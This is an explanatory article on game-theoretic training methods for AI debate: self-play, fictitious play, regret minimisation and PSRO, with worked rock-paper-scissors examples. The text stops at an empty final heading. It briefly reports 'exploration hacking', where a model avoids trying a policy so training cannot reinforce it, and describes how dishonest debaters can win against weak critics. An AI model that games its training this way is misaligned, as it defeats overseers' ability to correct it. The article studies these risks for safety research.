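# Self-play, fictitious play and population methods for training debaters

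## Debate as a game, and what training is meant to reach

AI debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions whose answers their human supervisors cannot check unaided. Two systems argue about a question, a judge reads the argument and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, introduced the method in *AI safety via debate*. They reasoned that a person who cannot tell whether a long answer is right may still be able to tell who is right about one small step in it, and that two strong opponents will steer the argument to the step that matters.

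The debaters learn by competing, so what they learn depends on where the competition settles. The intended end point is what game theorists call an equilibrium, and they can measure how far a given player is from it. Both ideas matter because the argument that debate makes systems honest is about how debaters play at equilibrium.

### The rules

In the simplest version, both debaters see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The judge may be a person, or a model that predicts what a person would decide. Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes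 only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the point on which the debaters still disagree, rather than everything there is to say about the two places. After training, developers can use the opening answer without running the rest of the debate.

The game is zero-sum, so what one debater wins, the other loses. Rewarding both debaters when both seem honest would require a definition of honesty to build into the reward, which nobody has, and two debaters with a shared reward could settle on the same lie. The rules do allow both to give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. In many later protocols, a proposer gives an answer and a critic argues against it.

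### Learning by reward

Reinforcement learning trains a *policy* by trial and reward, without a set of correct answers to copy. A policy is a rule that gives a player's probabilities over actions. For a language model, the policy is the neural network, which gives probabilities over the next piece of text. The model plays out many debates and receives a reward for each. A *policy-gradient* method then adjusts the network's weights to make text more probable if it preceded a better-than-usual reward and less probable if it preceded a worse one.

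Trainers usually add a *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, often the model before this training began. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty discourages the model from producing strange text that happens to score well. Some methods also penalise distance from the most recent version of the policy, which limits the size of each update.

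In debate, the opponent is part of the task, so the task changes as the opponent learns, whereas in most reinforcement learning it stays fixed. Irving and colleagues proposed using *self-play*, which trains a policy against its own current version. Self-play had already produced very strong players of Go and chess. It supplies an opponent of matching strength at every stage, so a weak policy only has to beat an equally weak one early in training.

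### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

Rock–paper–scissors is small enough to work through completely, with a win scoring 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A *best response* is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent, so the best response to a player who always throws rock is paper. A *mixed strategy* picks among actions, or among whole policies, at random with fixed probabilities. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Two players who always throw rock are not in equilibrium, since either would do better with paper. If both throw each option at random a third of the time, they are in equilibrium, because every reply to that mixture averages zero.

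Every two-player zero-sum game has a *minimax value*, the expected payoff that the first player can guarantee whatever the second does, and that the second can stop the first from exceeding. A player who uses an equilibrium strategy gets at least their side of that value against anyone. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents a general game-playing algorithm, describes this as perfect defence. The value is zero in rock–paper–scissors but need not be in debate, since criticising may be easier than proposing, or speaking last easier than speaking first.

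*Exploitability* measures how far a pair of policies falls short of the guarantee. Write J(π₁, π₂) for the first player's expected score when the players use policies π₁ and π₂; the second player's expected score is −J. The definition in Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, is

exploitability(π) = ½ × [ max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′) ]

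The first term is the score a best response would get against π₂. The second is the lowest score to which a best response could hold π₁. If both players always throw rock, paper scores 1 against the second player and holds the first player to −1, so exploitability is ½ × [1 − (−1)] = 1, the highest possible in this game. If both players use the uniform strategy, both terms are zero, so exploitability is zero. If both players throw rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, so exploitability is ¼. In a debate with value zero and no draws, a best response that gains ¼ wins 62.5 per cent of the time.

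A related quantity, *NashConv*, is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' current scores cancel, so NashConv equals the bracket in the formula and exploitability is half of it, as *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) sets out. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) instead uses "exploitability" for the full sum, which gives "always rock" a score of 2.

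The same formula applies to a language-model debater, but nobody can evaluate it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible statements a hundred pieces long, and the maximum is taken over every policy for choosing among them. Researchers can instead train an opponent and see how much it wins, which gives a lower bound on that maximum. Each question also defines its own zero-sum game, as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) points out, while a trained network is one policy for all of them. A debater can therefore seem hard to beat on average and still be easy to beat on some kinds of question.

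### Honesty at equilibrium, and away from it

The argument for debate starts from Irving and colleagues' central claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that some form of gradient descent, such as self-play, can find an approximate equilibrium. Training could fail to find one even if they are right about how debaters behave in equilibrium.

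In one of their examples, Alice states how many prime numbers there are below about a billion, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits it again, and after about thirty rounds the dispute is down to a single number, which the judge can test. If Bob always names a false half, every lie loses, so Alice's best response is to tell the truth. If Bob guesses instead, and Alice keeps the error in only one half each time, he has to guess right thirty times in a row to find it, which happens about once in a billion debates. Lying then almost never loses, so training gives Alice no reason to stop, even though the rules are the same.

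The theorem behind the example has the same limitation. If both debaters play optimally, a judge who can perform only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Irving and colleagues' experiment also did not test whether training produces optimal play. A judge program that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time. But the debaters were search procedures with full access to the judge, built to approximate optimal play without any learning.

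*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) bounds how close to equilibrium the players must be to guarantee accuracy in one protocol, where a prover breaks a claim into sub-claims and an estimator assigns them probabilities. Under conditions on the questions, the paper proves that the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in every approximate equilibrium where the prover commits to a policy first and the estimator responds. "Approximate" means that the players lose less than ε/ρ^(d+1) by not playing optimally, where d is the depth of the argument and ρ measures how strongly a conclusion depends on its sub-claims. In the paper's example of a conclusion that two thirds of the scientific literature supports, ρ is 4. At depth 3, guaranteeing 95 per cent accuracy then requires the players to lose less than about 0.00004, in a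 game whose final round alone can give a reward close to 1. Real debaters may well be accurate even when they play much further from optimally, but the proof does not cover them.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) separates two claims that a developer would have to support. The first is that the system rarely errs at an approximate global equilibrium, and the second is that training has reached one. The paper offers much less support for the second. Rewards that level off are evidence of a local equilibrium, where small changes to either policy bring no gain, but a very different policy might still do better. Training may never have found that policy, or the model may have avoided trying it so that it would not be reinforced, which is called exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues write that they do not currently know how to rule this out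 robustly.

### Why the order of turns matters

When statements alternate and both debaters see all of them, the argument is a game of *perfect information*, like chess, because whoever speaks next knows everything that has happened so far. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model the argument phase of debate this way and treat the judge as a fixed rule, not as a third player. If the game is finite and the debaters know the rule, backward induction solves it, starting from the last statement. For each possible transcript before that statement, the last speaker picks the statement with the best chance of winning the verdict. The previous speaker can foresee that choice and picks accordingly, and so on back to the opening. This gives an equilibrium in which neither debater needs to randomise.

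When debaters write simultaneously, the equilibrium may require them to choose at random. Suppose a proposer can support an answer with a derivation or a citation, and the critic can make one objection, which succeeds only if it addresses the support the proposer used. If the critic reads first, the critic always wins. If both write at once, the critic can learn to target any fixed habit of the proposer's, and in the only equilibrium each side chooses between the two options with equal probability and wins half the time. Replying is an advantage in this example, and Kovařík and Carey prove that in a simple model of debate the second debater does at least as well as the first. Irving and colleagues suggested simultaneous statements as one way to correct such an imbalance, but warned that the resulting game may be noisier or harder to learn.

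Even when each debater can see the other's turns, a model of limited capacity can make a perfect-information game behave like an imperfect-information one. For example, a critic that sees the proposal but is too weak to make use of it might produce a stock objection every time. It is then, in effect, playing the simultaneous version of the game.

Backward induction does not have to lead to the truth either. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, analyses agents that choose between two answers in turn, each seeing the earlier choices, and then present evidence. An agent scores if the judge adopts its answer, shares that credit with any others who gave the same answer, and loses a little whenever the judge is right. The truth is slightly easier to support. If there are two agents and they disagree, the judge adopts the truth, so the second agent names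 the truth whatever the first has said, and the first, foreseeing this, names it too. With three agents, the judge adopts the majority's answer, and the truth's small advantage no longer matters. If the first names the truth, the second gains by naming the falsehood, because the third will then side with the second and two winners share the credit instead of three. So the first names the falsehood as well, and all three are wrong. Sornwanee proves that any even number of agents will all name the truth and any odd number will all name the falsehood. These agents slightly prefer to mislead the judge, which agents in a strictly zero-sum debate do not, but the result is a fair warning that reaching equilibrium helps only if the protocol makes the equilibrium truthful.

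### How self-play can go in circles

Self-play repeatedly improves the policy against its current version, then makes the improved policy the new opponent. In rock–paper–scissors, if the first policy always plays rock, the best response is to always play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each new version beats the last, and from the third onwards each loses to the one two before it. A researcher who tracked only the win rate against the previous version would see 100% every time, even though exploitability stayed at 1.

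In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) trace the problem to the assumption that whatever beats the latest version also beats the earlier ones, a property called transitivity. This is true when each player has a single level of skill and the difference in skill decides the result. They prove that any symmetric zero-sum game between trained agents is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, in which wins against some opponents exactly offset losses against others. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic, so the size of debate's cyclic part matters, but the theorem does not determine it.

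Policy-gradient training moves in small steps rather than jumping to a full best response, but small steps alone do not ensure convergence. Rudolph and colleagues note that in games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, the unmodified method generally cycles, diverges or behaves chaotically. One family of remedies adds a penalty, such as the KL term, that keeps pulling the policy back towards a fixed reference.

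Another approach is to change the rules so that honest play is a *dominant strategy*, meaning that no other strategy does better, whatever the opponent does. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) design such a protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice supports a claim with sub-claims, and Bob either shows that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, which wins at once, or samples one to dispute. If Alice says that two thirds of studies support a claim when at most half do, a random draw from the supposedly supportive studies exposes the lie at least a quarter of the time. A debater with a dominant strategy does not need to keep adapting to its opponent, and Li and colleagues state that training towards such an equilibrium is much more stable in practice. Their paper consists of proofs, however, and this claim about practice is only an assertion. An honest Alice wins under these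 rules, but a dishonest Alice also wins against a Bob who has not yet learned to sample properly. Training therefore pushes Alice towards honesty only once Bob is a competent critic.

Irving and colleagues foresaw this kind of cycle. Both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws. Once there are no lies left to catch, they forget how to catch them. Then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. A pool of opponents from different stages of training can sometimes prevent this, and averaging over all past versions is an older form of the same idea. Irving and colleagues warned that a pool is not guaranteed to work. It is also not always necessary, since the first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, trained with one but later versions did not.

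## Fictitious play, from small matrix games to debate

Self-play can cycle because each new policy responds only to the one before it. In 1951 George Brown published *fictitious play*, a procedure in which each player responds to all of the opponent's past play. It approaches equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game, though sometimes very slowly. The equilibrium is an average over the whole history of play, which is awkward to build for a language model.

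### Brown's procedure

Brown wanted a way to calculate the value of a zero-sum game, so the two players are imaginary and play the same game over and over. In the first round, each picks any action. In every later round, each player

1. counts how often the opponent has chosen each action so far,
2. treats those frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy, and
3. plays a best response to it, with some rule for choosing between equally good actions.

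The procedure outputs each player's *average strategy*, which picks each action in proportion to how often that player has used it. Berger (2007) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown had the players take turns, so the second player's count already included the first player's newest move. In almost all later work, and in the following example, the players move at the same time.

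Suppose both players open with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. The game is symmetric, so they make the same throw in every round, and one set of counts describes both.

| Round | Both throw | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | paper | 1, 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | paper | 1, 2, 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | paper | 1, 3, 0 | 0.50 |
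| 5 | scissors | 1, 3, 1 | 0.40 |
| 6 | scissors | 1, 3, 2 | 0.33 |
| 7 | scissors | 1, 3, 3 | 0.29 |
| 8 | scissors | 1, 3, 4 | 0.25 |
| 9 | scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 0.22 |
| 10 | rock | 2, 3, 5 | 0.20 |

After round 4, scissors would have beaten three of the four throws and lost to one, for a net score of 2 over four games. Exploitability is therefore 0.5, higher than after round 3. After round 10, the average strategy is 20 per cent rock, 30 per cent paper and 50 per cent scissors. The best reply is rock, which gains 0.2 per game.

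The latest throw is always a single fixed action, so its exploitability is 1 in every row. If a researcher kept only the final policy, the right opponent would beat it in every game, even though the average of all ten policies is fairly hard to beat.

*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the full sequence for this game and tie-breaking rule: one rock, three papers, five scissors, seven rocks, nine papers and so on. The runs get longer, but each takes up a smaller share of the whole history, so the average circles closer and closer to the equilibrium. By Wang's formulas, exploitability after t rounds is about 2/(3√t), which is 0.022 after 900 rounds and 0.0022 after 90,000. Each tenfold improvement therefore takes a hundred times as many rounds. Reaching 0.00004, the margin in the earlier example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, takes about 280 million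 rounds even in rock–paper–scissors.

### How fast the average converges

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average strategies approach equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game. Her proof also implies that if the players have m and n actions, NashConv, which is twice the exploitability, shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)), where t is the number of rounds. This is a weak guarantee, because with a hundred actions each, the exponent is −1/198 and a tenfold improvement could take 10¹⁹⁸ times as many rounds.

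In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play converges at a rate of t^(−1/2) in every game, as it does in rock–paper–scissors. In *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, Daskalakis and Pan (2014) refuted the strong form of the conjecture, which allows ties to be broken in any way. They used a game in which both players pick one of n options and the first player scores 1 if they match. Ties between best responses are common in this game, and by breaking each one in the most harmful way, they slowed convergence to t^(−1/n). They did not refute the weaker form, which requires a fixed or random tie-breaking rule, and their simulations of random games were consistent with it. Later work proved the t^(−1/2) rate for the same matching game when each player breaks ties in a fixed order.

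Wang refuted the weaker form too, with a ten-action game in which fictitious play has no ties after the first round and converges at a rate of t^(−1/3). The game contains three linked copies of rock–paper–scissors, and play stays in one copy for a long stretch before moving to the next. The links cancel the progress made in the other copies, so each stretch in effect starts over.

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that the exponent can be arbitrarily small. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player in which the rate is t^(−1/k), again with no ties after the first round. They build these games by repeatedly adding actions to rock–paper–scissors that make play retrace its earlier course. With 76 actions per player, the rate is t^(−1/8), so a tenfold improvement takes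 a hundred million times as many rounds. The proof assistant Lean has checked the construction.

These games are designed to make convergence slow, and nobody knows whether debate resembles them. Abernethy and colleagues leave open the question of which properties of a game ensure the t^(−1/2) rate. There is therefore no basis for assuming that debaters would converge at that rate, but no evidence that they would do worse either. Two further results limit what the convergence theorem promises. Daskalakis and Pan cite a proof that players may need exponentially many rounds, relative to the size of the game's description, before they play any action that belongs to an equilibrium. If honest argument is the equilibrium of debate, debaters could take that long to make their first honest argument. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) shows that in some games the average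 never settles on one strategy, however the players break ties. Since Robinson's theorem still holds, the average must keep drifting among strategies close to equilibrium.

Outside zero-sum games, the average may not approach equilibrium. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley gave an example with three actions per player, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a draw is worse for both players than a loss. If one player opens with rock and the other with paper, the loser switches to beat the winner, the new loser does the same, and the cycle continues forever. The length of each stretch between switches is proportional to all the play before it, so the latest stretch always makes up a large share of the history and the averages never settle.

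Debate is zero-sum in its basic form, but trainers often add other terms to the reward. Robinson's theorem still applies if the added term penalizes a debater for the length of its own output or for its own distance from a reference model. Such a penalty does not depend on the opponent, so each player's best responses are the same as in a zero-sum game where each player's penalty is added to the opponent's reward. The theorem no longer applies if both debaters receive a bonus when the judge is right, because the bonus gives them a partly shared interest.

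### Replacing the counts with neural networks

Brown's procedure needs a count of past actions and an exact best response. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), which adapts fictitious play to negotiation between language models, explains why neither is practical in language. The same text almost never occurs twice, so the counts are useless, and nobody can search all possible texts for the best response.

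Poker has a milder version of the same difficulty, because a player meets too many situations to keep a separate tally for each. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) introduced *neural fictitious self-play*, in which each agent trains two networks. The first uses reinforcement learning on recent games to learn which actions score best against the other agents, which gives an approximate best response. The second learns to imitate the moves the first has made over the whole of training, so it approximates the average strategy.

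The imitation network trains on a fixed-size store of past moves, in which every move is equally likely to be kept, however old it is. When Heinrich and Silver kept only the most recent moves, training diverged.

At the start of each game, an agent picks its best-response network with probability η, the mixing parameter, and its average network otherwise. Agents need to play their averages so that opponents learn to beat an average, and their best responses so that there are new best-response moves to imitate. Heinrich and Silver set η to 0.1, so opponents mostly face the average, shifted slightly in the direction it is about to move. Progress stalled when η was 0.5.

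In a game with several turns, a correct average of past policies weights each policy's reply at a position by the probability that the policy would have reached that position. Suppose half of a debater's past policies open with a derivation and defend it, while the other half open with a citation and would abandon a derivation if they had to defend one. Averaging their probabilities turn by turn without these weights produces a debater that opens with a derivation half the time and then abandons it in half of those debates, which none of the past policies would do. Neural fictitious self-play obtains the correct weights without calculating them, because the store holds moves from whole games.

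In Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck, the average network came close to equilibrium. Heinrich and Silver also trained agents by ordinary deep Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, and had a separate network imitate their average play without influencing it. That network did not approach equilibrium. They attribute the failure to the agents' experience, which was repetitive and covered few situations because every opponent was playing its latest strategy. For debate, this suggests that debaters have to train against the average to get the benefits of fictitious play, and that averaging the saved versions after ordinary self-play is not enough.

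A small pool of past opponents is also only a partial substitute for averaging over all past play. Heinrich and Silver compare replacing members of such a pool to updating the average in large steps. In their experiments with exact calculations, progress leveled off when the step size was constant, and smaller steps ended closer to equilibrium. Random noise in the best response did less damage, slowing improvement but not stopping it.

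Averaging over past opponents may matter less when debaters take turns and see everything. Heinrich and Silver note that in finite zero-sum games of perfect information, responding only to the latest opponent converges without averaging. But the method they refer to computes a best response at every position, including those that never arise in play, while a trained debater learns only from the positions it encounters.

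### What an average policy would be for a language model

The most faithful way to implement an average policy is to keep a folder of saved models, pick one at random before each debate, and use it throughout. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a thousand versions would take up 140 terabytes.

Researchers who study a related game, in which two models compete to write the response that people prefer, usually reject this option. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) calls storing and running all past models prohibitive, and *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) makes the same objection. The objection to running them seems overstated for debate, since only the chosen model has to run. Storage is also a smaller problem if training changes only a small set of added parameters. A more serious drawback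 is that the mixture includes every early, weak version. The first rock still makes up a tenth of the average after ten rounds, and a user of an averaged debater would sometimes get an answer from a model that had barely begun training. Policy-space response oracles allow other weights, however, and fictitious play is the special case in which every past policy gets the same weight.

A second option, as in neural fictitious self-play, is to train one model to imitate text from all the past best responses. Stored transcripts take up far less space than stored models. But the imitator has to reproduce the variety of the old policies in the right proportions, and it must be trained alongside the debater.

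A shortcut that takes fewer resources is to average the weights themselves. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues do this with Nash-EMA, which keeps a running average of past weights that favours recent ones. They describe it as inspired by fictitious play and as a first-order approximation to a mixture of past policies. The approximation is reasonable when the policies are similar, but averaging the weights of a network that always plays rock and one that always plays paper won't necessarily produce a network that plays each half the time.

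*Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) represents policies as plain-language instructions instead of weights. A language model reads the opponent's past policies and writes a single policy to represent an equal mixture of them, and the other player then looks for a best response to it. The summariser is told to keep the principles that the policies share and the tactics that recur, which could lose the variation between policies that the average is meant to capture. If three past policies always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, they share no principle, and the only faithful summary is an instruction to choose at random.

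Wang and colleagues remove the need to average policies. Their method penalises distance from a reference policy and periodically replaces that reference with the latest solution. They prove that, in the idealised game, the current policy itself then converges to equilibrium.

### Regret, and what a best response cannot do

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, use the theory of repeated games to study what a debater would need in order to learn equilibrium play when there are too many possible texts to list. If a response is n bits long, there are N = 2ⁿ possible responses, and n may be in the hundreds or thousands.

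Their measure of learning is *regret*. After T rounds, a player's regret is the total reward that the best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves, minus the reward the player did earn:

Regret(T) = max over k of Σₜ u(k, yₜ) − Σₜ u(xₜ, yₜ)

Here u is the player's reward, xₜ and yₜ are the player's and the opponent's actions in round t, and k is any fixed action. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round goes to zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of the players' average strategies equals half the sum of their average regrets. So if both players have low average regret, their average strategies are close to equilibrium.

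Brown's fictitious play works when both players follow it, but it does not guarantee low regret against every opponent. Because it is predictable, an opponent who knows the tie-breaking rule can win every round of rock–paper–scissors. Over T rounds the player then scores −T, while at least one fixed throw would have scored zero or better.

Standard algorithms fix this by keeping a weight for every action and choosing at random according to the weights. This is impossible with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ actions. Chen and colleagues therefore assume the player has an *oracle*, a subroutine that solves a certain kind of problem in one step. A *pure* oracle takes the opponent's past strategies and returns the action with the highest total reward against them. Finding that action is the best-response step of fictitious play, and a trained debater does it imperfectly.

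A pure oracle is not enough to keep regret low. Suppose that in every round the text with the best record so far earns 0 and every other text earns 1, as if the opponent in a debate had always prepared a rebuttal to the one argument the player is about to use. A player who follows the oracle earns nothing, and regret grows by 1 per round, until each of the N texts has had the best record.

Better algorithms can reduce the N in this example to about √N, but no further. Chen and colleagues describe this result as unavoidable regret of order √N, but the theorem they cite is about computing time. In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) prove that no algorithm with a pure oracle can guarantee average regret below ½ in less than about √N steps. The two statements are connected because a player whose average regret is still ½ after √N rounds has a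 total regret of ½√N. For texts of 1,000 bits, √N is about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. Hazan and Koren prove a similar bound for approximating the value of a zero-sum game when both players have best-response oracles, so the limit applies to fictitious play as well.

That is a worst case over all games of a given size, but debates have a good deal of structure. Many texts mean the same thing, and most are irrelevant to the question. Chen and colleagues analyse a simplified game in which only a few texts earn much reward, and prove that their algorithm soon concentrates on them. But they do not show that real debates have the structure that would make a pure oracle sufficient.

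### Adding noise to the best response

In the example, the player can remove the difficulty by adding a random amount to every text's record before choosing the highest, because the opponent then no longer knows which text to prepare for. This method, called *follow the perturbed leader*, goes back to James Hannan in 1957, and Abernethy and colleagues describe it as a smoothed variant of fictitious play. Chen and colleagues call a subroutine that makes this noisy choice a *smooth* oracle. With one call to the oracle per round, expected regret is at most of order √(T ln N).

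The difference is enormous because N now appears only inside a logarithm. For texts of 1,000 bits, ln N is about 693, so, ignoring constants, average regret falls to 0.1 after about 70,000 rounds.

However, the theorem assumes that each call to the smooth oracle takes a single step, when most of the difficulty is in computing the oracle's answer. Taken literally, the oracle has to draw an independent random number for each of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts and find the text with the highest total. Hazan and Koren note that the original efficient form of the method needs rewards with a simple, low-dimensional linear structure, and nobody has shown that rewards for arguments have that structure.

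Training with a KL penalty may be a practical substitute for a smooth oracle. Chen and colleagues' proofs use the fact that, with one type of noise, the probability of choosing a text is proportional to an exponential function of its total past reward. A policy that maximises its average reward minus a KL penalty has the same form, except that it also weights each text by its probability under the reference model. So a debater trained this way against all its past opponents would roughly imitate a smooth oracle if training came near the optimum and the penalty shrank as the history grew. Chen and colleagues did not try this.

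Their main new algorithm also limits a second kind of regret, called *internal regret*. This is what a player could have gained by replacing one action with another every time, for instance by citing a source whenever it had appealed to intuition. The algorithm treats every replacement rule as an option, chooses among the rules with repeated calls to a smooth oracle, and then finds a strategy that the chosen mixture of rules leaves unchanged. Both kinds of regret stay of order √(T ln N), but each round takes at least T oracle calls, or about five billion over 70,000 rounds. Low internal regret matters mainly in games that are not zero-sum. As Chen and colleagues say, low ordinary regret is enough for zero-sum debate, and the simpler perturbed-leader method already achieves it.

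### The debate experiment

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge. They used 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could see the passage. Each debate had up to five exchanges, and after each one the judge gave the debaters feedback and its probability for each answer.

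The experiment compared three ways of adding noise with a control in which the models always chose their most probable next word. The first added a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.2, to the probability that each debater saw. The second had the debaters sample their words at a temperature of 0.8. The third did both. The judge picked the correct answer more often in all three conditions than in the control. It did so most often in the third, the only condition with a statistically significant gain (p = 0.045). The judge also abstained less often in that condition than in the control (p = 0.035).

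This is weak evidence even for the claim that noise helps. The test was one-tailed, and a two-tailed version would give a p-value of about 0.09. With three noisy conditions, one had a fair chance of looking good by luck. The control may also have been a poor baseline, because its judge often gave both answers a probability near one half.

The experiment does not test follow the perturbed leader. That algorithm learns over many rounds, and in each round it looks for the best response to everything the opponent has done before. In the experiment, the models' weights never changed and debaters carried nothing over between debates, so the only history was the transcript of the current debate, at most five exchanges long. The algorithm adds noise to the past record of every possible text before choosing the best, while the experiment added noise to one number in a prompt or to the choice of words.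 Chen and colleagues measured how often the judge was right, which the theorem does not predict, and did not measure regret or exploitability.

A real test would train debaters over many rounds, each time against the full record of earlier opponents, and then train a new opponent to see how much it could win. In a December 2023 talk, *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan said that the algorithm was not yet practical and was useful for now as a source of ideas, such as where in a debate to add randomness.

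## Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

Like fictitious play, double oracle and its neural-network descendant, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keep past strategies. They work out which ones are worth playing and respond to those, rather than weighting them all equally. In games that suit them, they need far fewer rounds than fictitious play, but each round of PSRO requires a full training run for each role.

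### Double oracle

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, wanted to plan a robot's path past sensors whose positions an adversary chooses. Listing every path and every placement makes the game too big to solve quickly. But if the probability of each placement is known, finding the best path is a routine shortest-path problem. Their algorithm, double oracle, therefore relies on best responses. Each player starts with one arbitrary strategy, and in every round the algorithm

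1. solves the *restricted game*, in which both players may use only the strategies found so far,
2. finds each player's best response to the other's equilibrium mixture, searching the whole of the full game, and
3. adds both best responses to the players' lists.

The algorithm stops when neither best response improves on the mixture. No strategy in the full game would then help either player, so the two mixtures are an equilibrium. Step 2 also measures progress, because the scores of the two best responses bound the value of the full game from above and below. The gap between the bounds is NashConv, which is twice the exploitability.

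In rock–paper–scissors, with both players starting from rock, the algorithm runs as follows.

| Round | Strategies found | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | rock | paper | 1 |
| 2 | rock, paper | paper | scissors | 1 |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | one third each | none gains | 0 |

Rock has no weight by round 2 because paper beats it. The algorithm reaches the exact equilibrium by round 3, whereas fictitious play still has an exploitability of 0.022 after 900 rounds. But exploitability stays at its maximum until the algorithm has found every strategy in the game.

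Double oracle saves the most time when the equilibrium needs only a small share of the possible strategies. In McMahan and colleagues' robot problems, it finished in 14 to 47 rounds. On the largest problem they also solved directly, linear programming took 8,713 seconds and double oracle took 18.

### From strategies to trained policies

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended double oracle to games where nobody can compute an exact best response. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a population of policies for each role, starting with one that acts at random. It repeatedly plays each policy for one role against each policy for the other and records the average results in a payoff table. The table defines the *meta-game*, a small game whose actions are the policies. A *meta-strategy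 solver* uses the table to compute a meta-strategy for each role, which is a mixture over that role's population. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy for each role against opponents drawn from the other role's meta-strategy. PSRO adds the new policies to the populations and repeats the process.

For debate, this would mean drawing a stored critic at random before each practice debate and training a proposer against it, then doing the same with the roles swapped. The stored opponents don't change during a training run, so the new debater has a fixed task, which it never has in self-play.

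The choice of solver determines which method results, as Lanctot and colleagues show.

| Weights on the opponent's policies | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| all on the newest finished policy | iterated best response |
| all on the policy still in training | independent reinforcement learning (self-play, if one policy plays both sides) |
| equal on all finished policies | fictitious play |
| equilibrium of the meta-game | double oracle |

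Suppose the population consists of rock and paper. Iterated best response trains against paper and finds scissors, but then trains against scissors alone and goes back to rock. Fictitious play trains against an equal mixture of rock and paper, and the best response to that is paper again. Double oracle trains against paper and finds scissors, which completes the population.

Under equilibrium weights, a policy with zero weight never appears in training, so new policies may not learn to exploit its mistakes. Irving and colleagues foresaw a similar problem, in which debaters forget how to catch lies that nobody tells any more. To keep every policy in training, Lanctot and colleagues gave each one a minimum probability. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, instead used a rule that favours opponents the learner often loses to.

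PSRO originally used a population because agents overfit to the partners they train with. In a laser-tag game, two agents from the same training run scored 30.4 points between them on average. Agents from separate runs of the same training scored 20.0, a loss of 34 per cent, and on another map the loss was 72 per cent. With a parallel version of PSRO, the losses on these maps fell to 5.5 and 15 per cent. Laser tag is not zero-sum, so these figures do not measure exploitability, but they show how misleading it can be to test agents only against their own training partners. Using only the newest policy instead of the mixture made the loss larger on two of the three maps and smaller on the third.

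### Approximate best responses and rising exploitability

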